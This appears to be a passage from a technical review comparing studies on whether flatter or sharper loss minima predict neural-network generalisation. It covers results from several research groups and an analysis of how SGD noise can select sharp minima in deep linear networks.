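The finite-scale trace with the function norm had a low contradiction rate in most rows, even in a pool of 309 networks that mixed four architectures and two optimisers. The weight length did well within single groups of normalised networks trained with SGD, but not in the pool. The size of the noise usually mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue, and the contradiction rate often fell as the noise grew.

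Some of the low rates come from making few predictions. For the 30 ResNet-18 networks in the first row, the adaptive trace alone orders 55.4 per cent of pairs wrongly and the function norm alone 25.7 per cent. If both are wrong on a share b of all pairs, they agree on a share of

1 − 0.554 − 0.257 + 2b

and b must be 1.2 per cent of that. The two measures therefore agree on only about 19 per cent of the pairs, and the impressive rate of 1.2 per cent says nothing about the other 81 per cent. On those pairs, the network with larger class scores has the smaller trace, as one would expect if confidence lowers curvature. The finite-scale trace and the function norm agree on about 63 per cent of the pairs, so their rate of 1.5 per cent means much more.

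The wide residual network without normalisation is the clear failure. The best of the sixteen combinations gives it a contradiction rate of 27.7 per cent, hardly better than the 29.1 per cent from the function norm alone. Discarding many runs did not cause the failure, since 47 of the 48 networks reached the required training loss. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would explain this group or a third factor is missing.

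### The last layer of convolutional networks

Taleghani and colleagues weight their exact last-layer trace by the squared lengths of the filters, which gives a version of relative flatness. As written, their formula omits the products between different filters that relative flatness includes. Adding the same vector to every filter therefore changes their measure, but not relative flatness or the predicted probabilities.

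In one study, researchers fine-tuned 84 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and random seed. The rank correlation between their flatness measure and the generalisation gap was 0.76, which means the measure ordered roughly four in five pairs of networks correctly. The networks trained with SGD were flatter and had smaller gaps than those trained with AdamW, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the optimisers.

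The correlation was weaker in other architectures, at 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16, where the measure explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the gap. A correlation of 0.12 is too weak to be useful for choosing a network, though Taleghani and colleagues call the relationship consistently positive across architectures.

Their experiment on data augmentation contains a reversal much like the invented one. They trained 20 networks with each of four methods:

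| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Gap | Their sharpness measure | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 0.265 | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Crops and flips | 82.1% | 0.179 | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 82.2% | 0.178 | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 80.6% | 0.194 | 5.04 | 0.73 |

The gap equals the test error in every row, so the networks must have fitted their training data almost perfectly. Within each group, sharper networks had higher test error. Across the four group averages, however, the rank correlation is −0.4, and the flattest group has by far the highest error. The measure could help someone choose among networks trained with the same augmentation, but using it to choose the augmentation would lead them to use none.

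They also tried flatness as a signal for when to stop training. Across 40 runs, the usual rule of stopping when validation loss no longer improves ended training after 40 epochs on average, with 79.7 per cent test accuracy. The flatness measure never settled within the limit of 100 epochs, so the runs that waited for it trained to the limit and reached 81.6 per cent. The experiment therefore shows only that these networks improved with longer training.

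### Regularised networks

Mason-Williams and colleagues controlled their comparisons more tightly. For each of ten random seeds, they trained one network without regularisation and several others with weight decay, augmentation or SAM, all with the same starting weights and order of examples. The table gives averages for ResNet-18. Higher values of relative flatness mean sharper minima.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, training accuracy | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, relative flatness | CIFAR-100, test accuracy | CIFAR-100, relative flatness |
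|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 | 53.0% | 32 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 | 52.1% | 137 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 | 55.6% | 124 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 | 54.3% | 360 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 | 69.7% | 2,767 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 | 70.5% | 4,197 |

On CIFAR-10 the sharper method is more accurate in every comparison, so the rank correlation between sharpness and test error is −1. On CIFAR-100 it is −0.71. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with the Fisher-Rao norm as the sharpness measure instead, it is about 0.2, so the pattern does not hold everywhere.

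One reason may be that the two sharpest networks on CIFAR-10 are also the two that did not fit every training image. They are also much less overconfident. The average difference between stated confidence and accuracy was 1.4 percentage points for augmentation with SAM and 18.6 for the baseline. Lower confidence raises the last-layer curvature, so these results may reflect the networks' confidence more than their smoothness. The networks are well matched by seed but not by training loss.

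Varying the radius within which SAM searches for the highest loss gave a more complicated pattern. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.0025 produced networks that were flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline, with a test accuracy of 73.3 per cent. A radius of 0.25 gave a test accuracy of 83.5 per cent and a relative flatness of 4,876. At 0.5 the networks underfitted. They had the smallest gap, 1.6 points, and would have ranked best in a study that correlated sharpness with the gap alone, but their test accuracy was the lowest, at 62.9 per cent.

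Mason-Williams and colleagues also studied 240 networks trained with two learning rates and two batch sizes. Flatter minima were strongly associated with smaller generalisation gaps among the unregularised networks, but there was no such relation among those trained with augmentation and SAM. They therefore warn against comparing sharpness across architectures or training settings, citing Simpson's paradox.

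In another experiment, between 0 and 100 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels were scrambled, and sharpness was measured on the original data. Relative flatness rose from 34 to 47, and the Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283. Here the sharper networks did worse, the reverse of the regularisation results. Most of the rise in the Fisher-Rao norm probably comes from the labels themselves, because the norm uses the gradient of the loss, and a network that has memorised wrong labels has a large loss on the right ones. Relative flatness, which does not depend on the labels under cross-entropy, rose by only about 40 per cent.

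### More training data

Fan and colleagues varied the amount of training data. They measured flatness by moving the trained weights in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1, and they estimated the volume of the low-loss region from the distances. If the loss is quadratic around a minimum with zero loss, the distance in a typical random direction is

√(2cD / tr H)

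where c is the threshold and D the number of weights. A trace four times as large halves the distance. The link to volume is looser, because the estimate raises each distance to the power D before averaging, so the few flattest directions dominate. The random directions are also scaled to the sizes of the filters, as a partial correction for layer rescaling.

A network trained on 60 handwritten digits reached 67.5 per cent test accuracy, and the same architecture trained on 60,000 reached 97.7 per cent. Both networks are minima of the loss on the 60 digits, but the worse one occupies a larger region of weight space. Flatness on the small dataset therefore ranks the two networks in the wrong order. Fan and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that sharp minima with low test error exist on the small dataset, but training rarely finds them because they take up so little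 of weight space.

Fan and colleagues also trained networks on a small dataset plus some wrongly labelled examples. The resulting minima were smaller than normal and generalised poorly. As little as 3 per cent of wrong labels was usually enough to shrink them noticeably. Both good and bad extra data made the minima smaller, so sharpness does not indicate quality in this comparison either.

When the data stay fixed, the usual relation between larger regions and higher accuracy holds again. SAM gave larger regions and somewhat higher accuracy than AdamW, and small batches had the same effect. An exception was modular arithmetic, a task on which test accuracy can jump long after the training loss has levelled off. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the region shrank steadily while accuracy rose sharply.

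### Why SGD can favour sharp minima

Much of the interest in these correlations comes from the idea that SGD prefers flat minima and that smaller batches strengthen this preference. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) analyse a model in which the preference can reverse. The model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. The labels are a linear function of the input plus noise.

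They start from the modified loss of Smith and colleagues, which adds a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. Many weight settings reach the lowest training loss. When the learning rate is small, the penalty leads SGD to those with the least gradient noise, which need not be the flattest.

A network with two inputs, two outputs and two layers shows the difference. Let both inputs be independent with variance 1, let each true output equal the matching input, and let the weight matrices be diagonal:

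W₁ = diag(p, q), W₂ = diag(1/p, 1/q)

For any p and q the network computes the true function exactly. Its weight trace is

2(p² + q²) + 2(1/p² + 1/q²)

which is smallest at p = q = 1, where it equals 8. Now suppose the labels have noise of standard deviation a on the first output and b on the second. The average squared gradient of a single example is

(a² + b²)(p² + q²) + 2(a²/p² + b²/q²)

With equal noise on both outputs, this is also smallest at p = q = 1, so SGD selects the flattest solution. With unequal noise the two minima separate, because a large outgoing weight 1/q adds little gradient noise when the second output has almost none. SGD then makes that weight large and the incoming weight q small:

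| Noise on the outputs | p² | q² | Trace that SGD selects | Smallest possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.014 | 146 | 8 |

These values agree with the formula that Xu and colleagues prove for any number of layers. In that formula, the selected trace rises as the noise becomes more uneven, although they describe the opposite in their introduction. The selected trace does not depend on the starting weights and can be arbitrarily large.

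Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, so it would stay at the minimum p = q = 1 if it started there. In this model, batch noise therefore makes the minimum sharper whenever the label noise is uneven, whereas Keskar and colleagues observed that small batches led to flatter minima. Xu and colleagues confirmed that switching from SGD to full-batch training stops the sharpening. The networks in the table all compute the same function and so have the same test error, although their traces differ 18-fold.

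The theory covers only linear networks and vanishingly small learning rates. But the Hessian trace also increased as the label noise became more uneven in all the experiments with ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, for both regression and classification. A batch-size sweep could therefore give a positive correlation on one dataset and a negative one on another, even if flatness relates to test error in the same way on both.

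### The correlations side by side

The table lists each result by what varied between the networks. Positive values mean that sharper networks had a higher test error or a larger gap.

| Study | What varied | Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Many settings, over 10,000 networks | Sharpness combined with weight size | 0.36 to 0.40 (granulated Kendall) |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Several settings | Top eigenvalue | Negative in some settings |
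| Hong Liu and colleagues | Language models with equal pretraining loss | Weight trace | Positive, strong |
| Cheng and colleagues | Learning rate, batch size, weight decay, momentum | Adaptive trace | −0.70 to 0.21 (Kendall) |
| Cheng and colleagues | The same | Finite-scale trace | 0.07 to 0.88 (Kendall) |
| Cheng and colleagues | The same, with four architectures and two optimisers pooled | Adaptive trace | −0.35 (Kendall) |
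| Cheng and colleagues | The same pool | Finite-scale trace | 0.33 (Kendall) |
| Taleghani and colleagues | Learning rate, batch size, optimiser | Last-layer flatness measure | 0.76, 0.44 and 0.12 in three architectures (Spearman) |
| Taleghani and colleagues | Augmentation, group averages | Last-layer flatness measure | −0.4 (Spearman) |
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Regularisation, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Relative flatness | −1 and −0.71 (Spearman) |
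| Fan and colleagues | Amount of training data | Volume of the low-loss region | Negative |
| Fan and colleagues | Batch size, or SAM against AdamW | Volume of the low-loss region | Positive |
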